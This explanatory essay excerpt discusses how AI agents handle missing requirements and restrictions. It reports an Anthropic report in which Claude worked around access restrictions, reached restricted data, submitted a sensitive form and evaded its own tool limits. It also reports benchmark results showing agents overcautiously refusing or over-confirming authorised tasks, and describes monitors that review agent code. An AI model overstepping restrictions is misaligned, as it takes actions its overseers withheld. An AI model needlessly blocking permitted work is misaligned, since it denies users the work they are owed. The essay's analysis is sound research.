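The main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a monitor finds most of the deleted requirements and reports little else. Eight models released in 2026 scored between 0.12 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 0.49 (Kimi K3), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.46. Sun and colleagues organised the code into a graph that links each condition to the resulting operation and its outcome. With this graph, the range rose to 0.22–0.56, although one model did very slightly worse.

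SpecGAP tests monitors that review existing code, so it doesn't measure whether the agent that wrote the code would have noticed the gap. Other benchmarks, such as Ambig-SWE, test whether coding agents ask for missing information as they work. Sun and colleagues also examined five research tasks in which the coding agent Codex made a questionable choice or overlooked a problem. In one task, the plan named two measures of success, accuracy and recall, without giving either priority. Codex asked the user about this only after the researchers added a review step, and the user chose accuracy. Because there were only five cases, all selected, they can't show how often Codex misses such problems.

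Another part of the benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision that would cause the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The best model scored 0.52 out of 1. Long sessions were harder. Three monitors that worked from the raw record pointed to the right evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. Users who delegate the longest tasks therefore get the least help from this kind of review, which also comes only after the agent has acted.

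### When access is missing

An agent may find that it can't open a file, log in to a service or use a website without paying. An administrator may have forgotten to grant access, may not have expected the agent to need it, or may have withheld it to keep the agent out.

A restriction is better evidence of a deliberate decision than a missing penalty is. Someone usually has to do some work to set up a password, a fee or a limit on a tool, while a designer can omit a rug by forgetting about it. The decision may still not have been about the agent's particular case, since a rule meant to stop mass downloads can also block a single harmless request. The agent can't easily judge this, because it sees the restriction but not the reason for it.

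The possible losses also favour stopping. Suppose working around a restriction saves an hour if the restriction was a mistake, but creates 100 hours of repair work if it was deliberate. The agent should then stop if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the restriction was deliberate.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's model, Claude, took during tests and internal work. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data behind a restriction, and got around the limits of one of its own tools. In most of the cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact of the cases found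 so far to be minimal.

The report shows that the model sometimes treated a restriction as an obstacle to get past. Because the report is a collection of examples, we can't tell from it how often this happens in ordinary use. We also can't tell from the actions what the model inferred about the restrictions. It might have taken them for technical faults, recognised them as deliberate and gone ahead anyway, or never considered why they were there. Any of these could lead to the same action, just as different combinations of preferences and planning can explain the same behaviour in a person.

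Researchers could help to separate them by giving an agent the same task and the same block with different messages, such as "not set up yet", "not permitted" or no explanation. An agent that takes the reason into account should report the fault in the first case and stop in the second. If the agent works around the block equally often in all three cases, its behaviour doesn't depend on the reason. When Anthropic assessed separate, more serious incidents in September 2026, it made a comparable change and found that the model continued even when the transcript made it clearer that the setting was real.

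### What developers tell their models about silence

AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, including when instructions leave something out. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Model Spec covers how models should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. OpenAI also sets firm safety boundaries. Developers may direct the model within those boundaries, and users may direct it within the limits that developers set.

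Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to unstated standards, and to follow a business's unusual restriction if there could plausibly be a legitimate reason for it, even if the business doesn't give one. The guidance on obstacles is more specific. If Claude can't see a way to do a task as specified, Anthropic considers it much better to report this than to get around a safeguard. Under this guidance, most of the cases in Anthropic's October report are failures to follow an existing instruction, so they don't show a gap in the guidance.

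Both companies thus want their models to fill in missing requirements generously and to obey limits even when no reason is given. This fits the difference between a requirement and a permission, but a model still has to recognise which is missing. An owner who asks for a clean rug and has saved a card on the cleaning company's website might have meant the agent to use the card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already support the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

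Published guidance can also make silence more informative by giving owners and agents shared expectations, like those that let a robot take its owner's silence as a sign that the rug mattered. This works only if the owner knows the guidance and the model follows it consistently. Yang and colleagues found changes between versions of the same model, which suggests that developers can't yet count on such consistency for everything they leave unsaid.

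### The case for informed abstention

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that agents proceed too readily because developers reward them for finishing tasks. On a typical benchmark, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. An agent that stops to ask may run out of steps and score nothing. Some tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

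They propose informed abstention, in which the agent pauses before a particular action, names what is missing and takes a specific step to resolve it. There are three triggers:

- If a tool requires information that the user hasn't given, such as which of two employees should get a bonus, the agent asks for it.
- If the agent can't confirm something about the current situation, such as whether its last action worked, it makes one limited check and hands over to a person if that fails.
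- If the next action would commit the user to something important without clear approval, the agent describes the action and asks for permission.

The first two triggers concern missing facts, and the third concerns missing permission. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a program outside the language model check for all three just before each tool runs. That program still makes the checks if text in a prompt or on a website causes the model to ignore its instructions. The people who deploy the agent decide which actions need approval, so this doesn't have to be inferred from the wording of a request.

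The test used 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them, something necessary was missing and the agent was supposed to pause. The other 24 were complete, and the agent was supposed to go ahead. The table shows results for five of the seven models. Each cell gives the percentage of incomplete tasks in which the agent paused or the system blocked it, and then the percentage of complete tasks that went through without needless interruption.

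| Model | No special instructions | Instructions in the prompt | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 / 79 | 83 / 4 | 90 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68 / 71 | 78 / 79 | 90 / 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 / 92 | 63 / 83 | 88 / 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 / 29 | 76 / 8 | 90 / 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 / 46 | 82 / 63 | 91 / 92 |

Instructions in the prompt made GPT-4o keep asking for confirmation that the user had already given, so it completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was overcautious even without special instructions. The external checks did better on both measures for every model in the table except Llama, which completed fewer authorised tasks with them. External checks can therefore improve safety without interrupting the user more often.

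The test makes pauses look less disruptive than they would be in practice, because five out of six tasks called for one. Suppose that something is missing in only 50 out of every 1,000 actions. At the rates in the table, adding the checks to Llama would stop about 18 more of those 50 actions, but would also interrupt about 158 more of the 950 with nothing missing. That is nearly nine needless interruptions for each useful one, which may be acceptable when the agent is deleting a database but not when it is renaming a file. People who see many needless requests may also start approving them without reading, which would make the useful ones less effective.

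Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian treat the strictness of the approval check as adjustable, so those who deploy an agent can require explicit approval for irreversible actions and let routine ones through. The test has only 24 complete tasks, each worth about four percentage points, which is too few to determine the best setting.

Informed abstention helps less when a requirement is missing from the instructions. The booking form for the rug cleaner may ask for an address, a date and approval of the price. An agent that has all three will pass every check, even if it has chosen a company that uses bleach. The automatic checks in the engineering study had the same weakness. To fill such a gap, the agent has to rely on its general knowledge. It can tell the owner what it assumed, for example that the rug needs a gentle method, so that its choice is easier to review. The note takes the owner a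 few seconds to read and doesn't hold up the work unless the assumption is wrong.

The checks also require someone to decide in advance what information each tool needs and which of its actions require approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team could do this quickly for a fixed set of payroll tools, but they expect it to become a governance problem when an agent can use hundreds of services. Until someone has made those decisions, an agent that finds no rule about a payment or a deletion should assume that it doesn't have permission.
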